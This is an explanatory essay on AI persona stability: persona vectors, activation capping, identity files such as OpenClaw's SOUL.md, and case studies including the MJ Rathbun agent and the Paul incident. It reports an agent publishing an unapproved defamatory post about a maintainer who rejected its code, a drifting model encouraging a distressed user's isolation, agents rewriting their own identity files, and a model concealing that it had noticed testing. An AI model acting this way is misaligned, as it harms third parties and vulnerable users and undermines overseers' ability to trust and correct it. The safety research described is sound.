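Fine-tuning can change traits that nobody meant to change. In one of Anthropic's experiments, models trained on mathematics problems with mistakes in the answers became worse at mathematics, more malicious, more flattering and more likely to make things up. Across different training sets, the change in a trait correlated strongly with how far the model's activations had moved along that trait's vector.

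One remedy is to steer against the unwanted trait after training, whenever the model is in use. This reversed the personality changes but also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The other remedy, preventative steering, adds the *unwanted* vector during training. Training changes the weights until the model's replies resemble the examples. If the examples are somewhat malicious and the software is already adding malice to the activations, the weights don't need to change to produce it. When training ends, the software stops adding the vector, and the model loses most of the malice. Anthropic compares this method to a vaccine. It kept the models' behaviour good with little or no drop in their MMLU scores.

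An obvious worry is that such a strong intervention could do damage when the training data is harmless. The researchers made a preliminary check with correct answers to medical questions:

| Version of the model | MMLU score | Medical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.4 | 12% |
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 4% |
| Training with the evil vector added | 72.3 | 4% |

The steered version learned just as much medicine and kept its general knowledge. This result comes from only one data set, but it suggests developers could use the method as a precaution. The experiments tested only the default assistant, and steering might do more damage to the wanted traits of an invented character.

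### Screening conversations before training

A developer can also use the vectors to check training data before training. The software compares each example reply with the reply the model would have given. If the example scores 5 for flattery and the model's own reply scores 3, training on the example will push the model towards flattery. If both score 5, training on it will have little effect on how much the model flatters.

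Anthropic tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples with the largest differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the examples with the smallest differences usually showed less. This was still true after another model had removed all examples that openly displayed the trait, so the method finds influences that someone reading the text would miss.

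Some examples of romantic or sexual role-play activated the flattery vector. Companies that make AI companions have many such conversations and sometimes train on them, so they may be making their characters more flattering even if no reply in the training data looks like flattery. Developers still have to decide what to do with the conversations that screening flags. A romantic companion should be affectionate, and removing every flagged conversation might also remove the affection.

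### 275 roles and one main axis

Each persona vector describes one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters, and the default assistant's position among them, in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used Claude to help draw up a list of 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each role. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judging model removed replies in which the model didn't take on the role. The researchers averaged the activations from the remaining replies to get a vector for each role, and did the same for replies from the default assistant.

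They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most, then the next most important direction, and so on. Depending on the model, only 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, even though each vector has thousands of numbers.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost were at one end, and roles such as the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the far end on the consultant's side, but somewhere in the middle on the other main components. In these models' representations, characters therefore differ most in how much they resemble the default assistant.

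Lu and colleagues turned this into a simpler measure, the Assistant Axis:

axis = average for the default assistant − average over the roles

This direction is similar to the first component, and researchers can calculate it for any open model without assuming that the first component represents the same thing in that model.

Steering along the axis changed the models' behavior as expected. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After being steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, the models often began writing in mystical, theatrical prose.

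Part of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered pretrained models along it, the models more often completed sentences about their job as a therapist or consultant would. Fine-tuning probably built the assistant largely from the kinds of helpful people described in the pretraining text.

### Which conversations move the assistant

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users and recorded how each assistant moved along the axis. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed in their usual range during coding and writing help, but moved a long way towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

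The user's latest message mattered most. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Technical questions, requests for instructions and small, well-defined tasks kept the assistant in place. It moved away when users shared painful feelings, asked for a particular writer's voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience.

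This fits the finding in *Persistent Personas?* that characters fade fastest in practical conversations. It also suggests that Jonas's grief would make Bram less like an assistant, but this is an inference, because Lu and colleagues gave their models no character to play in these conversations.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a possible reason for the effect of strong feelings. They studied a small Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. One feature was active whenever the model wrote a story and in most role-play, but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant replies. When the user expressed stress, it was active in up to 23% of replies, some of which contained stage directions or other theatrical touches. Suppressing the feature moved these replies back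 towards the assistant's normal style. An upset user can apparently switch this model into the mode it uses for fiction. A Llama model entered a similar mode more slowly, over several turns.

A model can leave the assistant's usual range without becoming harmful, but it does not automatically keep the assistant's good behaviour. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer an innocent question in each of the 275 roles and then asked it something harmful. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies at the assistant's end were very rarely harmful.

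### A floor under the activations

To stop the assistant from drifting, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. Ordinary steering pushes every reply, whether it needs it or not. Capping sets a minimum position on the axis and changes only activations that fall below it:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the axis scaled to length 1, h·v for the position along the axis, and τ for the minimum. In an invented example with v = (0.8, 0.6) and τ = 2, capping treats two replies like this:

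| | Ordinary reply | Drifting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Activations h | (3, 1) | (1, −0.5) |
| Position h·v | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| min(h·v − τ, 0) | 0 | −1.5 |
| Activations after capping | (3, 1) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| New position | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The formula leaves the ordinary reply unchanged. For the drifting reply, it adds 1.5 times v, just enough to reach the minimum. Everything at right angles to the axis stays the same, so a reply about tides should still be about tides.

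Capping a single layer did too little. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of the network, worked best. The researchers tried several values for the minimum and chose the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded while mapping the roles.

The researchers measured harm with 1,100 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved a few scores slightly. The researchers chose the best setting using these same tests, so results on new material may be somewhat worse. About four in ten of the harmful replies remained, so capping can't replace other safeguards.

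### The same conversation with and without capping

In one of the paper's case studies, a user tells Qwen about a traumatic experience they are afraid to mention to anyone else. Qwen presents itself as someone who will always listen without judging. The user withdraws further and considers going off-grid, and Qwen supports the idea. When the user says they will never talk to anyone else again, Qwen replies, "I will be with you forever". It also misses what may be a reference to suicide. Its position on the axis falls slowly throughout the conversation.

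Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. Qwen was still supportive, but it gently suggested contact with other people. The conversation was designed to provoke drift. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance, the replay doesn't show how a real person would have reacted to the better replies.

An assistant that promises to be with a user forever has drifted, but a romantic companion that makes the same promise may be following its definition exactly. The effect on a lonely user could be just as bad. Capping changed the reply in this example because the reply was out of character for the assistant, so it would also change many harmless things a companion says.

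### Bram at the wrong end of the axis

Capping keeps a model close to its default assistant, but most invented characters are meant to differ from that assistant. "Pirate" is one of the roles least similar to Qwen's default assistant, and a gruff, superstitious ferry captain like Bram is probably close to the pirate. If Bram's normal replies scored the same as the drifting reply in the table, capping would raise every one of them to the minimum. He would still know about tides, but he would probably sound less gruff and more like a helpful consultant.

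Some of Bram's character would survive capping. In another of the paper's examples, capped Qwen still played its assigned role but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. An operator would want something close to this from a villain in a game. But none of the four tests measured how well a capped model plays a character, so it is unclear how much of Bram's manner would remain.

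It is also hard to tell how many characters such a minimum would affect. Only a quarter of the recorded replies fall below the 25th percentile, but Lu and colleagues also write that this value is about the default assistant's average, which should be higher than most characters reach. An operator would have to measure where a particular character falls relative to the minimum before turning capping on.

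Lu and colleagues note that replacing "min" with "max" in the formula turns the minimum into a maximum. A maximum on the Assistant Axis would keep Bram from becoming too much like an assistant. An operator could set both limits to keep him within his normal range. If his good replies lie between 0.2 and 1.0, the software would lower a reply at 1.8 to 1.0 and raise one at −0.5 to 0.2. Lu and colleagues didn't try this on invented characters.

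Even if it worked, the limits would not stop Bram from turning into a ghost or a bard, because the axis measures only how far a character is from the assistant, and either of those could have the same position as Bram. A maximum would also keep him out of the region where harmful replies are rarest. If Jonas said he wanted to die, Bram should become more like the assistant, so the operator would have to remove the maximum whenever a conversation became serious.

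Danilov and colleagues found that their Gemma model kept some of the assistant's traits when it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each role and for the default assistant. Features connected with the assistant's identity were also often active in the four roles. Both kinds of feature were almost absent for characters in stories the model wrote.

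If larger models work the same way, Bram is mostly the default assistant with a captain's manner on top, so it is not surprising that he slips back into being the assistant. A designer who wanted a truly gruff Bram could ask the model to write him as a character in a story. That might also remove some of the assistant's good habits, such as offering reassurance. Danilov and colleagues did not test how safe the story characters were. Their main model has only 4 billion parameters, but they confirmed the main findings on a Llama model twice that size.

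### Anchoring somebody other than the assistant

Another way to stop a character from drifting would be to find its own direction inside the model and steer towards that. The closest attempt so far is *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted models to play human users convincingly, so that developers could test chatbots on these simulated users. But models tend to play users who are polite, thorough and cooperative, much like the default assistant.

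The researchers took 720 real conversations and had Qwen 3.5 9B comment on each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Subtracting the assistant's average activations from the user's gave a direction for the user role. This direction pointed away from most traits typical of an assistant, such as being cooperative and accommodating. Steering the model towards it made its messages shorter and more casual.

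They then had the model play a confused student in mathematics lessons and compared its messages with those of real students:

| Share of messages with | Real students | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering made misunderstandings about as common as in real life, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes and hardly changed the frequency of questions.

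The steering also made individual students less distinct. When the prompt included a description of a particular student's writing style, stronger steering lowered the simulated student's overall similarity to the real one from 3.49 to 3.20 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the description covered how the student interacts, very light steering raised the score slightly, from 3.19 to 3.24, but strong steering lowered it to 2.97. The direction represents users in general, so it pushed each student towards the average user. A direction for "old sailors" would probably make Bram more like a typical old sailor and weaken individual traits such as his interest in crosswords.

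The written description worked much better than the steering. Without any description, strong steering raised the similarity score only from 2.61 to 2.73. A full description, with instructions to reason first and to match the real message length, raised it to 3.50.

A direction made for one specific character could avoid the averaging, but a single vector may be too small to represent a complicated character. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that compressing a backstory of about 200 tokens into 384 numbers preserves the main trait but loses secondary ones, such as the liberal opinions that an otherwise very conservative character holds on a few subjects. The character also fades as the conversation grows, because the vector stays the same while the amount of text competing with it increases. The paper's method reduces this fading by anchoring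 the character again during the conversation.

Activation capping does not seem to have an equivalent for invented characters yet. For now, a short reminder of Bram's definition is the better-tested way to keep him in character. Steering is more useful for a single trait that is hard to control with words, such as flattery, in a model the company runs itself.

### How far to trust a reading

A reading of the activations can also be wrong. Jeong and colleagues compared the unsteered model's position on the user direction with how realistic its messages were. The correlation was 0.43 across 3,150 conversations, and 0.31 after they allowed for reply length. A correlation of 0.43 means the reading accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in realism. The reading can show whether a change to the prompt has made a character better or worse on average, but it is too imprecise to judge a single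 reply.

Newer tools describe activations in sentences instead of giving them a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description contained the important information. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but had not mentioned it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed such findings by other methods.

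*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its efforts towards safety work of this kind, partly because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, so its text reveals less. Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

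These monitors are for detecting misbehaviour, which is a different task from noticing that a ferry captain has become too polite. The operator of an open model could still use a persona vector as an alarm that needs little compute. If Bram's flattery score rises over several days, somebody should read the conversations and ask him the standard test questions before changing anything.

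## Characters that edit their own description, 2026

Reading a model's activations requires access to the model's internals, which most owners of personal agents don't have. These owners set their agent's personality in a text file instead. In early 2026 a program called OpenClaw made it common for the agent to edit this file too, so a character could rewrite its own definition when its owner wasn't watching.

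OpenClaw is a free harness built by the developer Peter Steinberger. It connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps and lets the model work with files, websites and other programs. On 30 January, Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that the project was two months old, had changed its name twice and had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

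### The file called SOUL.md

An OpenClaw agent reads its identity file, SOUL.md, at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several of these agents. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file for tone, opinions, humour and bluntness, and keeping operating rules in a separate file. It also advises keeping SOUL.md short and not turning it into a life story.

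OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains the default text, which owners can replace. It begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It tells the agent to help without first praising the question, have opinions, look things up before asking, and behave like a guest in its owner's life. A section on continuity says that the agent starts each session fresh and should read and update its files, which are its memory. If it changes SOUL.md, it should tell the user. The template ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

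Earlier systems had parts of this. MemGPT let a model rewrite a block of its own prompt, and the characters in Smallville drew conclusions about themselves and stored these as memories. OpenClaw combined the two in a product that thousands of people left running unsupervised with internet access.

An edit to the identity file, SOUL.md, matters more than a new memory because it becomes part of the system prompt, which carries more weight. A remark in a chat is one line among many, and the harness may never retrieve it. Suppose Jonas laughs when Bram, the ferry captain, insults the harbour master, and Bram adds "I say what others are afraid to say" to his file. The next session starts from that line, so Bram is a little ruder, Jonas laughs again, and Bram has a reason to edit the file again. The same could happen with something Bram read on a stranger's website.

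### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

The best-known agent with a troublesome identity file is MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that contributed to scientific software under the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. In February 2026 it submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because he had written up the task as an easy way for beginners to join the project, and because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code.

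The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice. It had researched him online but got some facts wrong. It then posted a link under the closed request and wrote "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison quoted on 12 February. It later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh (2026) describes the incident in four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code whoever had written it.

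About a week after the hostile post, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator called the project a social experiment and said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and scheduled most of its own work. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and said they had reacted to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

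The statement included an apology "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you", as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The statement did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It begins "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Its nine "core truths" include having strong opinions, calling things out, championing free speech and not standing down when right. Under "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, but "everything else is fair game".

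Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no trick for getting around a model's safety training and no instruction to attack anybody. Like the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, most of these rules would look harmless to an owner reading them quickly. They are riskier in an agent that can publish what it writes, because the bluntness its owner enjoys in private can harm other people.

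### Who wrote the post?

Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post on its own | 75% | It worked at regular intervals day and night; its research and long posts came too fast for a person; it apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent at any time and waited six days to come forward; nobody else has the full logs |
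| A person was posing as an AI | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people were behind many supposed agents elsewhere |

The activity record is Shambaugh's strongest evidence that an agent was at work. The account was active for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the hostile post appeared eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it can't rule out a short instruction from the operator. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post by itself, but pointed out that prompting one to do so is also trivial.

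Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers only whether the agent acted alone when it wrote the post. He gives no odds that it had also rewritten its own personality beforehand. He thinks the personality file was probably somewhere between one that the operator wrote and one that the agent changed step by step.

Several things suggest that the agent edited its own file. The default file invites the agent to edit it, many of the lines read like AI writing, and the operator claimed to have given little guidance. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up ideas there.

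The misspellings in "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" suggest instead that a person wrote those phrases, since language models rarely make such mistakes. The file also required the agent to report any changes, so the operator should have known about them if the agent obeyed. An operator facing public anger also has a reason to blame the software.

### Where the lines probably came from

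OpenClaw's own documentation suggests a simpler origin for much of the file. Its personality guide includes a prompt that owners can paste into their agent to make it rewrite SOUL.md with more personality. Six of MJ Rathbun's nine core truths closely follow this prompt, including the ones on brevity, swearing and humour. In two places the pronouns have switched sides:

| OpenClaw's prompt, written by the owner | MJ Rathbun's file |
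|---|---|
| "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." | "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." |
| "one sentence is what I get" | "one sentence is what you get!" |

This is how the text would look if an agent had followed the owner's instructions and written the result from its own point of view. The guide doesn't date the prompt, but OpenClaw is unlikely to have copied it from such a notorious file. If the operator used the prompt, the agent did edit its own personality, but in one step and on request, so the AI-sounding lines aren't evidence of gradual drift.

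Of the other three core truths, the one about being resourceful is a reworded default. "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" have no counterpart in the default or the prompt. They are also the two lines whose history the operator could not explain. Either the operator or the agent could have added them.

The most harmful edit to MJ Rathbun's file may have been the deletion of a rule to be careful with emails, tweets and anything public. Moltis' *System Prompt*, the documentation of another harness, reproduces an older and longer version of OpenClaw's default text that includes this rule. MJ Rathbun's file lacks the rule but shares phrases with that version that are missing from later ones, so it probably started from something similar. OpenClaw's prompt contains an instruction to delete every rule that sounds corporate, and a model could easily have counted this one.

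In July 2026, the default instruction in OpenClaw's template was still to be careful with external actions. By November, OpenClaw had changed it to require agents to check before any public action that nobody had asked for. The new wording would cover the hostile post, provided the rule was still in the file and the agent obeyed it.

Switching models could also have changed MJ Rathbun's behaviour. The operator used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Models differ in how they follow the same character text, and one may have followed "Don't stand down" more literally than the others. A history of SOUL.md would not show this, so an owner would also need a record of which model was running.

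### Twenty-five agents and their moral boundaries

The simulation *MicroVerse*, published in August 2026, directly recorded what agents do to their own descriptions, which a single incident with missing records can't show. It put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a 50-by-50 grid with a water source in the middle. Every agent used water at each step and died when it ran out. They could trade, talk, scavenge or attack each other.

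Each agent had two profiles and saw both whenever it chose an action. One was fixed and held the agent's original values, personality, goals and moral boundaries, such as not lying to others. The other began as a copy of the first, and the agent could edit it only during reflection. As in Smallville, reflection began when the total importance of new memories reached a threshold.

The software saved this profile at regular intervals and at the end of the run, whether or not the agent had changed it. An analysis of edits alone would miss every agent whose profile stayed the same. The environment did not enforce the boundaries, so an agent could promise not to steal and then steal.

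In nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, was about not deceiving oneself. One agent, Seraveth, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, revised its profile five times in one run and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception", but it never completed a trade.

A second experiment varied the threshold for reflection, with one run of 40 steps for each value:

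| Threshold | Agents that changed their profile | Average step of the first change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

Agents with fewer chances to reflect made fewer edits and made them later. This is close to a mechanical effect, since an agent couldn't edit until it had reflected, but it is still useful to designers because the reflection threshold is easy to set. Only eight agents changed anything, so it is unclear whether the threshold also affects the kind of edit.

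The researchers also checked whether ruthless characters become kinder. At thresholds of 40 and 80, the seven ruthless agents together gained two boundaries that protect others, and at 150 they gained none. Counting lines can exaggerate such changes. In one of the longer runs, the ruthless group ended with nine more boundaries than it started with, but after the researchers merged near-duplicates and sorted the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protect others was one.

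*MicroVerse* can't show why the agents made these edits. Scarcity may have changed them, or a ruthless character may have drifted back towards the model's default assistant. The reflection prompt may also have led the agents to describe personal growth, because it showed them their old and new profiles and asked whether they had changed. Separating these explanations would require a group of agents without assigned characters and a prompt without the comparison, and the study had neither.

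The sample is also limited, because the same 25 characters appeared in every run and many died before they could reflect. Hale died before reflecting in six of its nine runs. The researchers separated out the group about self-deception after seeing the results, and nobody has independently repeated that analysis. They also did not test whether agents behaved differently after adding a boundary. Since characters' descriptions of themselves are often a poor guide to their behaviour, the 111 boundaries are best read as a record of what this model tends to write when asked whether it has changed.

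### Paul, who was still in the transcript

A character can lose its identity even when its identity file is intact, if the harness stops sending the file to the model. Also in February 2026, a personal agent called Paul stopped answering as Paul. It ran on a customised version of OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5, and its user talked to it through the chat app Discord. The harness also sent it regular heartbeats, which are automatic check-ins that an agent answers with a fixed code if it has nothing to do. After several heartbeats, the user said hello. The agent replied that it could not send messages on Discord and referred to Paul as someone else. When the user objected that he was reading the reply on Discord, the agent went back to sounding like Paul.

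David Fraile Navarro investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, published in October 2026. He first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had worn the character away. But when he replayed the original conversation with Paul's definition in the system prompt, nothing went wrong.

The cause was that the harness added Paul's definition to the system prompt when it started a session, but not when it resumed one. Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording what the harness sent to the model. The system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second. The missing part contained Paul's definition, the heartbeat instructions and the information about Discord. The conversation history was still complete.

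He then ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. In 40 sessions the harness sent the definition only at the start, as in the original incident. In 37 of these, the agent spoke of Paul as another person, did not recognise the chat channel, or included the heartbeat code in its reply to the user. None of these failures occurred in the 20 sessions where the harness sent the definition on every turn.

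A single heartbeat was enough to cause failure, and more did not make it more likely. But the number of heartbeats changed how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half of the agents answered the greeting with only the code. After 15, none did, and the agents were more likely to explain that the message was for Paul.

The user would not have seen all of this, because the old delivery software removed the heartbeat code from messages. In 9 of the 37 failed sessions, this would have left nothing to deliver, and the agent would have seemed to ignore its user. In another 19, the user would have received the reply with the clearest sign of a technical fault, the code, removed. A companion's user could easily mistake either the silence or the remaining reply for coldness.

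### Represented and enacted identity

One objection from the user seemed to fix everything in the original incident, but the same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of the experiment's 37 failed sessions. Many of the other agents treated the objection as part of somebody else's conversation. One replied that it was still between the user and Paul and "not for me".

Most of the apparent recoveries were superficial. In a further test, Fraile Navarro asked agents that were chatting normally again, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their definition throughout. Those 17 also mentioned the model, typically describing themselves as Paul with Opus 4.5 "under the hood". Most of the recovered agents said they were Claude, and a few added that Paul was the name of the bot.

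Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme used for these counts after the raters disagreed about replies that mentioned both names. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the revision hardly changed the result.

He calls this the difference between represented and enacted identity. An identity is represented if the model has information about it, and enacted if the model speaks from it as "I". Paul's name and earlier messages were still in the context window, so Paul was represented, but the model was enacting Claude. In the same state, Bram's model could correctly tell Jonas that Bram captained a ferry for forty years and is fond of crosswords, but it would refer to Bram as "he" instead of "I".

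Many tests of a character's consistency would therefore miss this fault, because they ask about the character's biography, and an agent that has stopped being the character can still answer from the transcript. An ordinary chat is not a reliable test either, since agents without a definition replied normally when the greeting did not mention Paul by name.

It is less clear from the experiments why the model became Claude in particular. Its training favours that identity, but the experiments ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the tool's own system prompt remained in place. Either the training or that prompt could have led the model to identify as Claude. It is also unclear whether heartbeats do harm because they are automatic or because they contain nothing about the character. The second explanation is possible because a conversation full of Paul's personality had kept him going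 without the definition.

All the sessions used one model, which is now about a year old, and one kind of harness. But the software fault was not unique to Paul. Three months after the incident, someone independently reported that resumed OpenClaw sessions were running as generic Claude. OpenClaw then began sending the definition on every turn by default, but kept the old behaviour as an option, so some agents may still have the problem.

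### Controls on the identity file

MJ Rathbun had a doubtful file that worked as intended, and Paul had a good file that went missing. Most controls help with only one of these:

| Control | Doubtful text in the file | File not loaded | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A read-only original | Keeps the important rules | No help | *MicroVerse* used one but did not test it against having none |
| Version history | Shows each change and allows a return | No help | Tallam tested restoring old text, with partial success |
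| Approval of edits | Helps if the owner reads them | No help | Untested |
| Sending the definition every turn | Repeats the bad text too | Prevents the failure | 0 of 20 sessions failed, against 37 of 40 |
| Asking who is speaking | No help | Reveals the failure | Separated the two groups almost perfectly, but untested as an alarm |

A read-only original works only if something outside the model enforces it. An agent with command-line access can often change any file its owner can, and an instruction in SOUL.md doesn't prevent this. The harness should store the original where the agent can't write, and send it with every turn alongside whatever the agent has added. For Bram, the fixed part would contain his name, his manner and his limits, including the rule that he admits to being an AI. He could keep notes on Jonas in the editable part. The two parts can still conflict. If Bram writes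 "Jonas and I have no secrets and no rules", the model has to decide which part to follow, and *MicroVerse* did not examine how often agents follow the original in such cases.

Keeping a version history takes little effort, and OpenClaw recommends it. It would probably have settled the argument about MJ Rathbun within minutes. Shambaugh publicly asked for the file's history, but the operator never produced one. Version history is less useful for undoing a change, because restoring the old file leaves in place the memories saved under the new text. An owner who restores Bram's file should look through those too.

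The harness can hold a proposed edit until somebody accepts it, which is a stronger control than asking the agent to mention changes afterwards. But approval depends on the owner's patience, and the operator who wrote "you respond, dont ask me" would probably have accepted anything. Even a careful owner would have trouble judging "Don't stand down" just by reading it. A better procedure is to have the agent answer a few difficult messages, such as a rejection, an insult and a request to back down, with both the old text and the new, and to show the owner both sets of answers with the proposed edit. Nobody seems to have tested this on identity files yet.

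Some harnesses also check the file automatically. Nous Research's *Use SOUL with Hermes* explains that the Hermes agent scans SOUL.md for attackers' hidden instructions before using it. This is sensible for an agent that reads websites, but the scan probably wouldn't flag a line about championing free speech. If the file is missing or won't load, Hermes uses a built-in identity. That keeps a work assistant running, but a companion should probably stop and report the fault, because otherwise Jonas would unknowingly confide in a character other than Bram.

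Sending the definition on every turn has the best evidence and should be standard. The harness can also check that each request contains the definition before sending it. This takes almost no work and would have caught Paul's fault on the second turn. Asking the agent who it is, ideally in a copy of the conversation, is a useful extra check. That question would not have helped with MJ Rathbun, because the agent would have answered it correctly.

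For an agent like that, a limit on actions is more useful than any control on its description. If the harness had required a person to approve each blog post before it was published, the operator would have had to read the post about Shambaugh or knowingly approve it unread. This is true whether the operator, the agent or a pasted prompt had written "Don't stand down". Requiring approval is less convenient, because an agent that has to ask before it publishes can't be left alone for 59 hours.
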